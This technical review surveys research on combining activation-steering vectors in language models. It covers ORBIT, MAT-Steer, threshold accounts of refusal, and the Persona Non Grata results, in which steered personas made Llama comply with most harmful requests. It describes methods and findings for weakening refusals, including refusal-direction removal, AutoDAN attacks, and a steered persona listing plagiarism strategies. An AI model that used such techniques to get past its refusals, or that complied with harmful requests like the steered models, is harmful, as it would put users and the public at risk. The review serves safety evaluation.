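The test closest to a company's situation appears in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers combined a vector for the language of the answer with one for conciseness in Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. Each vector was added at its own layer, early for language and nearer the middle for conciseness (layers 6 and 14 in the smallest model). They chose layers and strengths by testing each vector alone, then steered the models' answers to 70 harmless English questions.

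They scored each combination on three measures from 0 to 1: the share of answers in the right language, the relevance of the answers, and how much shorter they were than unsteered ones. They then took the harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A low score on any one measure lowers the harmonic mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. If a model scores 0.9 for language, 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for brevity, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.25.

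The combination generally scored below a prompt that asked for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages on all four models. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst, so the largest model had no clear advantage.

Even an output that Kang and colleagues present as successful is poor. When asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is, Llama-3.1-8B replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. It didn't mention herd immunity.

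Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular, meaning their cosine similarity is close to zero. This was true of the language and conciseness vectors at most depths, but they overlapped slightly in late layers. Across the study, the combinations that lost the most of their intended effects tended to have cosine similarities further from zero.

The researchers call this support preliminary. The overlap appeared in late layers, but the vectors were added at early and middle ones. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same text, so it may partly reflect text length.

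### Setting coordinates instead of adding

If overlap causes crosstalk, a developer can try to separate the vectors before using them. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, do this in four steps:

1. For each vector, find the range of strengths over which its effect rises steadily, and relabel the ends of that range −1 and 1. For a power-seeking vector the range was about −0.6 to 0.5, and beyond it the effect flattened or fell.
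2. Write the activation as h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the steering vectors rescaled to length one and r is the part perpendicular to both.
3. Replace the coordinates z₁ and z₂ with the values that correspond to the desired trait strengths.
4. Add the pieces back together, with r unchanged.

For the warmth and brevity vectors above, the sum t + s has a dot product of 1.3 with each vector, because each dot product also includes the overlap between the two vectors. The sum's coordinates are 1 and 1, which show how much of each trait's vector it contains.

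Changing coordinates does not help by itself, however, because raising z₁ by 1 adds one u₁ to the activation, just as ordinary steering does. *Setting* z₁ to a fixed value is different because it gives little push to an activation that is already warm enough and more to a cold one.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with pairs of vectors for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and coordination with other AIs. Most pairs pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.62 to 0.87. They measured each trait by the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the answer that showed the trait and the one that did not.

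As the second trait's strength varied on the heavily overlapping pairs, the first trait's score had a standard deviation of 1.51 under plain addition and 0.83 under the new method, 45% lower. The new method also roughly doubled the range over which the first trait could be steered, from 1.55 to 3.22 with the second trait's strength at −1, and from 1.79 to 3.51 with it at 1.

Most of this gain seems to come from setting values instead of adding to them. Ogasawara and colleagues also set the traits one after the other without separating the vectors. The trait they set last was very stable (0.36), and the one they set first was not (0.98). The average of the two, 0.67, is lower (better) than the full method's 0.83. Separating the vectors is useful because it makes the order irrelevant and spreads the interference evenly, but it doesn't reduce the total.

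Nearly perpendicular vectors interfered with each other too. The wealth-seeking and myopia vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, yet under plain addition the wealth-seeking score moved by 0.57 as the myopia strength changed. This is evidence against using cosine similarity alone to decide which vectors are safe to combine.

### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates part of the activation. In setup, it builds a small space from two directions per trait: the difference of means, and the main remaining way in which the contrasting examples differ. Then, for each token:

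1. Take the dot product of the activation with each trait's main direction. If the result is negative, the token points against that trait, and its size becomes the trait's weight. Otherwise the weight is zero.
2. Add up the trait directions using these weights to get a target direction.
3. Split the activation into the part inside the small space and the part outside it.
4. Turn the inside part toward the target without changing its length, and put the two parts back together.

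Suppose the inside part is (−3, −4) on perpendicular axes for warmth and brevity. The weights are 3 and 4, the target direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the new inside part is (3, 4). Its length is still 5, so adding more traits cannot inflate the activation as it can with plain addition. The researchers needed an optional extra push for their best results, but it removes this guarantee.

They tested ORBIT on five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise), with GPT-4o-mini rating how strongly each answer showed the requested tones, from 0 to 10. The figures are averages over all combinations:

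| Model | Tones combined | Unsteered | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT beat addition for every pair of tones on average, but by less than half a point. With three tones, it did slightly worse than addition on two of the three models. Its advantage over addition was much larger for character traits such as deception and humor. For pairs of these traits on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT scored 4.03 and addition scored 2.50.

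An average across tones can also hide the loss of one of them. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score for the weaker tone in a pair fell by 0.08 points under plain addition and rose by 0.29 under ORBIT. With three tones, the score for the weakest fell by about a point under both methods.

### Learning when to apply each vector

A gate is a small learned formula that sets a vector's strength from the current activation. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, call their version MAT-Steer. It computes

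h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + Gₖ(h)vₖ, where Gᵢ(h) = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and the vectors. The training objective makes activations from bad answers resemble those from good ones. It also penalizes gates that open on text that is already good, gates that open too often, and vectors that overlap. Finally, the method rescales the result to the activation's original length.

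Adding vectors for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias to Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 49.9% to 61.9%. Results on the toxicity and bias tests improved by 9.5 and 8.6 points. TruthfulQA accuracy still reached 59.7% without the overlap penalty, which pushes the vectors to be perpendicular, so the penalty contributed only 2.2 points of the 12-point gain.

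Other teams have struggled to get similar results from MAT-Steer. Ghasemi and colleagues found that it hardly changed the character traits they tested, and Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce its data split or adapt its code.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), a third team that overlaps with Kang's, also had trouble. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, they found that the second attribute often had little visible effect. They dropped MAT-Steer from their comparison and proposed a simpler method that keeps ordinary difference-of-means vectors fixed and trains only the gates, with all the vectors switched on.

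They tested 126 pairs, each made of a language and a behavior such as formality or humor, on nine models. The comparison included K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which trains one classifier for all the traits and uses its gradients to decide which way to push. The scores are again harmonic means, here out of 100:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
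| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately, then combined | 64.8 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Training the gates together made the biggest difference. Gates trained separately scored 17.7 points lower, even though the steering vectors were nearly perpendicular, with low cosines between them. On Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the two gates push in opposite directions along their vectors more often.

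ORBIT's advantage over addition disappeared in this test, which suggests that the advantage depends on the traits and the setup. Plain addition may also have scored unusually low, because Gurgurov and colleagues added each vector at every layer. That is a much heavier intervention than the one by Kang and colleagues, who used a single layer per vector.

### What the studies measured besides target effects

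A vector can produce its intended style and still weaken refusals, as Li and Kasneci's conciseness vector did. Removing interference between style vectors does not address this. If unit-length warmth and brevity vectors are perpendicular to each other but each has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, their sum has a component of −0.4 along that direction, twice that of either vector alone.

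None of these studies tested whether combining style vectors changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. They mostly checked general ability. When van der Weij and colleagues applied vectors at separate layers, next-token prediction accuracy fell by a couple of percentage points at moderate strengths. Stolfo and colleagues rated the quality of responses, and Kang and colleagues rated their relevance.

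Gurgurov and colleagues found the largest side effect. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. With jointly trained gates, they averaged 63.9% with two vectors.

Ghasemi and colleagues come closest to measuring a side effect on safety, because their general tests include a short version of TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68 without steering, 0.71 when steered toward two traits and 0.70 with three. These scores are mildly reassuring about the model's knowledge of common misconceptions, but the test doesn't measure refusals.

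Nguyen and colleagues also report that their method beat its baselines on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Doing better than other steering methods does not show that style vectors leave a model's safety intact.

Gurgurov and colleagues deliberately steered refusal, truthfulness, bias and toxicity. In 108 of their combinations, they used a vector for one of these four alongside a language vector and a style vector, and jointly trained gates averaged at least 80 on every model. A deliberate safety vector can apparently keep working when combined with language and style vectors. The researchers did not test how the language and style vectors affected refusals without the safety vector.

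## Why the effects of combined vectors do not simply add

A developer who has tested three style vectors separately might predict their combined effect by adding the three changes in harmful compliance, but this prediction can be wrong. The model may refuse only when some internal signal is above a threshold. In that case, even if the vectors' effects on the signal add exactly, three vectors that each leave it above the threshold could together push it below. Later layers may also transform the vectors before they influence the answer, and a vector may have a different effect at another strength or alongside another vector.

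### A threshold for refusing

Suppose a model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score is above 7. A harmful request scores 10. A tone vector lowers the score by 1.2, a length vector by 1.0 and a persona vector by 1.4.

The model refuses with any one of these vectors, which leaves the score at 8.6 or higher, and with any two, which leave it at 7.4 or higher. With all three, the score falls to 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 and the model complies. A developer who tested each vector alone and every pair on this request would have seen no change in behavior.

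A real test uses many requests, some closer to the threshold than others. Suppose that scores for plain harmful requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and that adversarial prompts lower the mean to 8. The harmful compliance rate is then the share of requests that score below 7:

| Vectors applied | Plain requests | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 15.9% |
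| Tone | 3.6% | 57.9% |
| Length | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Persona | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| All three | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Forecast from adding the separate increases | 11.1% | 141.7% |

Adding the vectors' separate effects gives a forecast that is much too low for plain requests, because most of them start far from the threshold and cross it only when the vectors are combined. The forecast is impossibly high for adversarial prompts, because each vector alone pushes many of the same prompts across the threshold.

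A threshold would also help explain why steering usually changes compliance more on adversarial prompts than on plain requests. Steering shifts the model's activations by the same amount in both cases, but more adversarial prompts are close enough to the threshold for that shift to take them across it.

### Adding a vector to itself

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add one to itself, which doubles its strength. Any experiment that varies the strength of one vector therefore also tests whether effects add.

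Li and Kasneci ran such an experiment at six strengths with their vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, averaged over the three vectors. AutoDAN is an automated attack that writes adversarial prompts.

| Model and requests | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
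| Qwen2.5-7B, adversarial (refusal vocabulary) | −17.0 | −13.1 | −9.6 | 13.5 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AutoDAN | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 23.6 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

On Llama-3.1-8B with plain requests, a strength of 0.5 raised compliance by 0.4 points. Tripling the strength raised it by 24.4 points, far more than the 1.2 expected if effects added. On Qwen2.5-7B with prompts that target refusal vocabulary, the increase was smaller than the additive forecast, at 27.3 points instead of 40.5.

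A threshold would produce both patterns. Without steering, Llama complied with 1.5% of harmful requests on average, so most requests probably started far from the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 24.5%, so many probably started close to it.

A vector's effect sometimes grows more steadily with steering strength. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a vector for agreeing with users' opinions changed Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate by 59 points, and that a straight line fitted the change with an R² above 0.90. The worst fit, with an R² of about 0.50, came from using the same vector to steer sycophancy about facts.

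A high R² doesn't guarantee that effects add. A straight line fits Qwen2.5-14B's AutoDAN results from strength 0 to 1.5 with an R² of 0.97, yet tripling the effect at 0.5 predicts an effect of 31 points at 1.5, when the actual effect is 48.

On both Qwen models, the damage is concentrated at positive strengths, but on Llama, positive and negative strengths can each raise compliance. A threshold alone can't explain this for a single vector, because if adding the vector lowers the refusal score, subtracting it should raise the score.

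Averaging across vectors may exaggerate how often a single vector weakens Llama's refusals at both positive and negative strengths. Suppose one vector weakens refusals only at positive strengths and another only at negative ones. Each should strengthen refusals at the opposite sign, but this would barely show because compliance starts near zero and has little room to fall. Average compliance would then rise at both signs, even though neither vector weakened refusals at both. Separate results for each vector would show whether this is happening. If single vectors do weaken refusals at both signs, one likely reason is the general disruption that random vectors also cause.

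### What later layers do to a sum

Most current models rescale the activation before each layer uses it. In a common version, they divide it by its length and multiply by a constant:

n(h) = √d · h / |h|

Here d is the number of entries in the activation. (The model also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which doesn't matter for this example.)

Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 4 along the refusal direction, so the refusal component is 0.40 of the total length. A developer adds a style vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal direction. The total length grows to 14.1, and the refusal share falls to 0.28. Adding a second style vector of the same length, perpendicular to the first as well, brings the total length to 17.3 and the share to 0.23.

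Both style vectors have a cosine of zero with the refusal direction, but together they weaken the refusal signal that reaches later layers by 42%. They also dilute each other, so adding the second vector lowers the first one's share from 0.71 to 0.58. These vectors are very long relative to the activation, and shorter ones would dilute the signal less.

Methods that rotate activations, such as ORBIT, can avoid this by keeping the activations' length fixed. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a LessWrong post, argues that the researchers who proposed such methods hadn't adequately tested whether the length must stay exactly fixed.

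#### Rebuilding what an earlier change removed

Later layers can also compensate for a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, while a model recalled facts. Another attention layer then had a larger effect, which made up for part of the loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier component, partly to rescaling and partly to neurons that normally cancel some of that component's output. Suppose an early component adds 10 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. If a researcher removes the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10.

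This kind of compensation could make a combination of vectors more dangerous than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a main component contributes 5 to the refusal score, and a backup contributes 4 only when the main one fails. One style vector disables the main component, which lowers the score by only 1 because the backup takes over. Another disables the backup, which changes nothing while the main component works. Together they lower the score by 5, although their separate effects add up to 1. Unlike in the threshold example, the effects on the score itself don't add.

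*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions from a model's activations weakened the other in later layers. One was the usual difference-of-means direction, and the other was trained to be perpendicular to it. The experiment measured the effect layer by layer on 128 harmful requests. Researchers have not shown that style vectors interact this way.

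Wollschläger and colleagues also used an extra training objective to find refusal directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made adversarial attacks steadily more successful, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. Three style vectors that each weakened refusal along a different one of these directions could therefore do more damage together than any one alone.

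Later layers' rebuilding of the refusal direction may also be why subtracting that direction from a steering vector repairs so little of the damage. The subtraction applies only where the vector is added. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues instead remove the direction from the model's activations at every layer and every token, so no later layer can restore it.

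A model's recovery from steering can be visible in its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still active. This happened 3.8% of the time, and less often in smaller models. Switching off 26 internal features linked to recovery cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. A style vector that suppressed such features could therefore worsen another vector's side effects.

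#### Vectors at separate layers

When vectors enter at separate layers, their order can matter.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions related to moral reasoning at layers 5 and 10, then swapped their order. The swap changed the result by 0.719 on the paper's measure, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs. The researchers interpret the lower figure as evidence that the directions work independently. That reading is generous, because order still mattered about four fifths as much as it did for random pairs, and about eight of the 100 random pairs were less sensitive to it.

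The effects can also build up across layers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) added a sycophancy direction at every layer of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the vectors at their natural relative lengths, a strength of 3 made the models repeat a single token. Balancing the lengths across layers kept the models usable and made them more sycophantic than steering at one layer did. The same total strength can therefore have quite different effects depending on how a developer divides it among layers.

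### One direction with several effects

So far, this section has treated each vector as having a fixed meaning, even if its effects combine in complicated ways. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, questions that assumption too.

Hewitt challenges the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. One version, from Chris Olah of Anthropic, includes two claims that matter for steering: that adding two directions combines their concepts, and that lengthening a direction makes its concept more intense.

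Hewitt built a counterexample to each hypothesis. The first is a single vector that steers a model toward four tasks, each at a different strength. One task is writing with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. If the hypothesis were right, changing the vector's strength would have made the writing more or less negative, but it switched the model to another task.

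In the second counterexample, the sum of two vectors steers the model toward an unrelated third task. Similarly, adding a brevity vector to a warmth vector could weaken refusals even if neither does so alone.

The obvious objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, using gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until the model produces the desired responses. A vector computed as a difference of means might be more natural, and ordinary style vectors might never behave this way.

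Hewitt replies that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be linear.

Some evidence casts doubt on whether ordinary vectors are natural. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to split steering vectors for 950 concepts into recognizable features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. But the autoencoder may have split the vectors badly, so this doesn't prove that the concepts were missing from them.

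Hewitt's reply answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. The experiments show that a model *can* respond to a sum of vectors in a way unrelated to its responses to each vector alone, but a developer needs to know how often this happens with ordinary vectors. The closest example so far is the merged vector for opposing immigration, whose effect tended to reverse when van der Weij and colleagues combined it with four others. Trained style vectors are more suspect because training a vector alone at one strength doesn't control its effect at other strengths or in a sum.

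### How far to trust cosine similarity

The geometry of a combination is easy to calculate. The total push along the refusal direction is the sum of the separate pushes:

(α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ) · r̂ = α₁(v₁ · r̂) + … + αₖ(vₖ · r̂)

The total push along the refusal direction is more useful than the combined vector's cosine with that direction. If three perpendicular vectors of length one each have a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, their total push is −0.6. The cosine of their sum is only −0.35, because the cosine divides the total push by the length of the sum, which is about 1.73.

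*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust such calculations. It proves that changing one feature causes only limited distortion in the output when a model's activations are sums of nearly perpendicular feature directions. But the proof assumes that concepts combine by addition, which Hewitt disputes.

A steering vector can have a low cosine with one refusal direction and still cause damage along others. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular refusal directions in every model they tested. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five dimensions do not fully capture refusals made for reasons other than safety.

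A vector's effect on style also does not determine its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding perpendicular components to steering vectors made them only slightly less effective.

Making two vectors perpendicular doesn't ensure that their effects add. Ogasawara and colleagues removed the sycophancy component from a warmth vector, then steered toward warmth and away from sycophancy. The model still became less warm. They attribute this to a deeper entanglement between the two traits, but there may be a simpler explanation. They corrected only the warmth vector, so the sycophancy vector may still have pointed partly toward warmth, and subtracting it would have made the model less warm.

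The best evidence for cosine similarity is its strong relationship with harmful compliance in Li and colleagues' study, but they tested only single vectors. They also measured harm as the slope between steering strengths −1.5 and 1.5, which misses damage that occurs at both ends. For Llama-3.1-8B on AutoDAN prompts, Li and Kasneci's averages give a slope of only (29.9 − 23.6) / 3 = 2.1 points per unit of strength, although compliance rose by more than 20 points at both ends.

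Developers can reasonably use a combination's total push along the refusal direction to decide what to test first. A strongly negative total is a good reason to reject the combination or reduce its strengths. But a total near zero is little evidence of whether the combination is safe, so developers still have to test the vectors together at the strengths users will encounter.

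## Refusals under personas built from several trait vectors

The most direct evidence on combined vectors comes from *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which built personas by adding trait vectors together, then measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests. The traits are the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety).

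These vectors change content as well as style, since a careless persona may give bad advice and write sloppy sentences. But one of the personas is organized, thorough, kind and warm, which is close to what a company might want from a chatbot.

### How the researchers built and tested the personas

Of the 25 personas, ten set a single trait high or low and leave the others moderate, fourteen combine two to five traits, and one is neutral.

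To build each trait vector, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of sentences that differed in the trait but matched in length, topic and syntax. They took the average difference in activations and rescaled it to length one. A persona's vector is the sum of its trait vectors, with the sign reversed for low traits. The main experiment added this sum at a strength of 1 to layers 8 to 15 together, out of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

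The test set had about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, from medical advice to violence. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers. For comparison, they also gave the models the same personas through a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. In a third setup, they added five harmless example exchanges to that prompt.

### A kind persona that helps with harmful requests

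Llama-3.1-8B complied with 3.8% of harmful requests when prompted to adopt a conscientious and agreeable persona, and with 81.8% when steered toward it. That was the highest steered rate of any persona, higher even than for one combining narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Compliance was higher with steering than with prompting in all eight areas. It rose from 4% to 100% on violence and from 2% to 54% on manipulation, which had the smallest rise.

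In one example, the researchers asked how to plagiarize without getting caught. The prompted persona refused, but the steered one called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and started listing strategies.

The careless persona (low conscientiousness) went the other way, from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered.

This effect is much larger than Li and colleagues found with single vectors, which usually changed compliance with plain requests by less than 15 points. Combining traits is not the main reason, since openness alone gave 81.0%, almost as much as the pair, while conscientiousness alone gave 77.2% and agreeableness 72.3%.

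The other models reacted very differently. These are average harmful compliance rates, in percent, over the 24 personas that aren't neutral:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompts | Persona prompts with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

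### Comparing combinations with their parts

The appendices list every persona's rate, so it is possible to check whether a combination does more harm than its separate traits predict.

Two personas have to be left out. "Calm Manipulator" and "Psychopathy" have different listed traits but identical steered rates on all four models, so they probably got the same vector by mistake. Two others share a vector by design. That leaves eleven distinct combinations, seven of which appear here (harmful compliance in percent):

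| Traits combined | Llama, each alone | Llama, together | Qwen3.5-9B, each alone | Qwen3.5-9B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious, agreeable | 77.2, 72.3 | 81.8 | 3.5, 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Careless, disagreeable | 29.5, 45.3 | 73.0 | 7.5, 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Careless, anxious | 29.5, 8.7 | 73.8 | 7.5, 2.8 | 13.0 |
| Conscientious, agreeable, calm | 77.2, 72.3, 62.5 | 69.3 | 3.5, 8.0, 2.5 | 1.3 |
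| Careless, disagreeable, anxious | 29.5, 45.3, 8.7 | 70.8 | 7.5, 5.0, 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Conventional, introverted, calm | 40.7, 62.5, 62.5 | 78.5 | 2.8, 4.0, 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Conscientious, extraverted, disagreeable | 77.2, 48.0, 45.3 | 44.8 | 3.5, 2.8, 5.0 | 44.5 |

On Llama, five of the eleven combinations were more harmful than their most harmful single vector. Adding the vectors' separate increases often gives an impossible prediction, such as 146% for the conscientious and agreeable persona. The careless and anxious persona combines the two least harmful vectors on this model. Adding their increases predicts about 34%, but the actual figure was 73.8%.

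The Qwen3.5-9B results are more worrying for a deployer, because testing each trait vector alone would have missed almost all of the damage. Conscientiousness, extraversion and disagreeableness each gave 5% or less, compared with 2.8% for the neutral prompt. Adding their separate effects predicts about 6%, but the three together gave 44.5%.

Most combinations on this model had much milder effects, and two were safer than any of their traits alone. Adding calm to the conscientious and agreeable persona cut its compliance rate from 23.5% to 1.3%. An open, introverted and agreeable persona also complied with 1.3% of requests, although its traits alone gave rates of 4.8%, 4.0% and 8.0%.

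A threshold for refusing would explain most of these patterns, including forecasts that are too low on Qwen3.5-9B and too high on Llama. The calm vector also fits, because if it strengthens refusals, the effect would not show when the vector is used alone and compliance is already close to zero. The open, introverted and agreeable persona does not fit, because each of its traits alone gave a higher rate than the neutral prompt.

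### Where the geometric account works and where it fails

Li, Yang and colleagues attribute the Llama results to overlap between the trait vectors and the refusal direction. Averaged over layers 8 to 24, the conscientiousness vector points against refusal more than any other, with a cosine of −0.164. Only the neuroticism vector points toward refusal, with a cosine of 0.079.

In the eight layers they actually steered, agreeableness opposes refusal almost as much as conscientiousness does:

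| Trait | Average cosine with refusal, layers 8–15 | Harmful compliance, trait high | Harmful compliance, trait low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

For four of the five traits, the version that points against refusal did more harm. The exception, extraversion, has the cosine closest to zero.

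The push along the refusal direction predicts harmful compliance for single-trait personas but not for combinations of traits. Across the ten single-trait personas, the correlation between the push and harmful compliance is about −0.76. Across the eleven combinations, the correlation for the total push is about −0.08.

The prediction fails badly for the careless, disagreeable and anxious persona. Its vector pushes more strongly toward refusal than any other persona's, yet the model complied with 70.8% of harmful requests. It complied with 69.3% under the conscientious, agreeable and calm persona, which uses exactly the opposite vector.

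In these results, all five trait vectors raised compliance above the unsteered 3.8% in both directions, although high neuroticism raised it only slightly. This shows that a single vector can weaken refusals at both signs, which Li and Kasneci's averages for the same model left open.

The most likely reason is the general disruption that random vectors also cause. Direction still matters a lot for single traits, as shown by the 48-point gap between high and low conscientiousness. But within the two pairs of exactly opposite combinations, the gaps are only 9 and 1.5 points, perhaps because the larger push makes disruption the main effect.

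A developer therefore can't assume that a combination of vectors is safe just because its total push is toward refusal. Li, Yang and colleagues limit their account to single traits on Llama, and mention that it does not capture the nonlinear behavior of combinations on Qwen3.5-9B.

### Steering strength on Llama

The Llama results may be due to overly strong steering, because the researchers rescaled each trait vector to length one but did not rescale the sums. The cosines between traits imply that the combined vectors are about 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as a single trait vector.

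Harm averaged 53% for single traits and 69% for the eleven combinations, and the length of the summed vectors probably explains some of the difference. But harm didn't keep rising with the number of traits. It averaged 76% for two traits and 68% for three, and the combinations of four and five traits gave 60% and 66%. Rescaling every sum to length one would separate the effect of combining traits from the effect of steering more strongly, but the researchers did not run this test.

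Steering at eight layers also increases the total change to the activations. If a trait's vectors at neighboring layers pointed the same way, the eight additions would sum to a length of 8 for one trait and nearly 14 for conscientiousness plus agreeableness. By comparison, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are only 2.5 apart at layer 8 and 7.7 apart at layer 24.

The researchers ran two checks on strength. In the first, they varied the strength from 0.25 to 2 for five personas, only two of which were combinations. Average harmful compliance rose steeply:

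| Strength | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful compliance | 11.3% | 33.8% | 54.8% | 66.9% | 70.2% |

At the two lowest steering strengths, the five personas' order of risk was nearly the reverse of their order when prompted (rank correlation −0.90), which suggests that strong steering is not the only cause of the reversal. But five personas is a small sample, and across all 24 at a strength of 1, the rank correlation was only −0.37. Some personas that are safe as prompts are dangerous as vectors, but the ranking as a whole does not reverse.

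In the second check, the researchers looked for the steering strength that expressed a persona about as strongly as prompting did. Another model rated the personality shown in answers to 50 everyday prompts. On average across three personas, a strength of 1, which the main experiment used, matched prompting most closely. For the conscientious and agreeable persona, 0.75 was a closer match, but the researchers did not report that persona's harmful compliance at that strength.

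So the Llama result does not depend on an unreasonably high setting, but its size depends heavily on the strength and probably on the number of layers.

### Steering strength on Gemma and Qwen

The steering may have been too weak on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B. On Gemma, every steered persona complied with 9.5 to 11.7% of harmful requests, compared with 10.7% under the neutral prompt. On Qwen, the range was 1.5 to 5.2%, compared with 4.3% under the neutral prompt.

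The numbers could mean that these models' safety mechanisms resist persona vectors, as Li, Yang and colleagues suggest, or that the vectors barely affected the models. The researchers used vectors of length one throughout and compared the strength of steered and prompted personas only on Llama.

A steering vector of a given length can have much less effect in one model than in another. Zhong and Li (2026, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*) used the same method to extract a compliant-persona vector from two models. At layer 20, the vector's natural length was 4.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. Scaling both to length one would leave about a fifth of the first vector's length and less than a thirtieth of the second's.

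Until someone confirms that the steered Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B models took on the personas, their low rates are weak evidence that the models are safe to steer.

### Models that reason before answering

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested ten personas on two 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before answering. When prompted with the personas, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B complied with 17.9% of harmful requests and QwQ-32B with 15.2%, so reasoning did not prevent harmful compliance.

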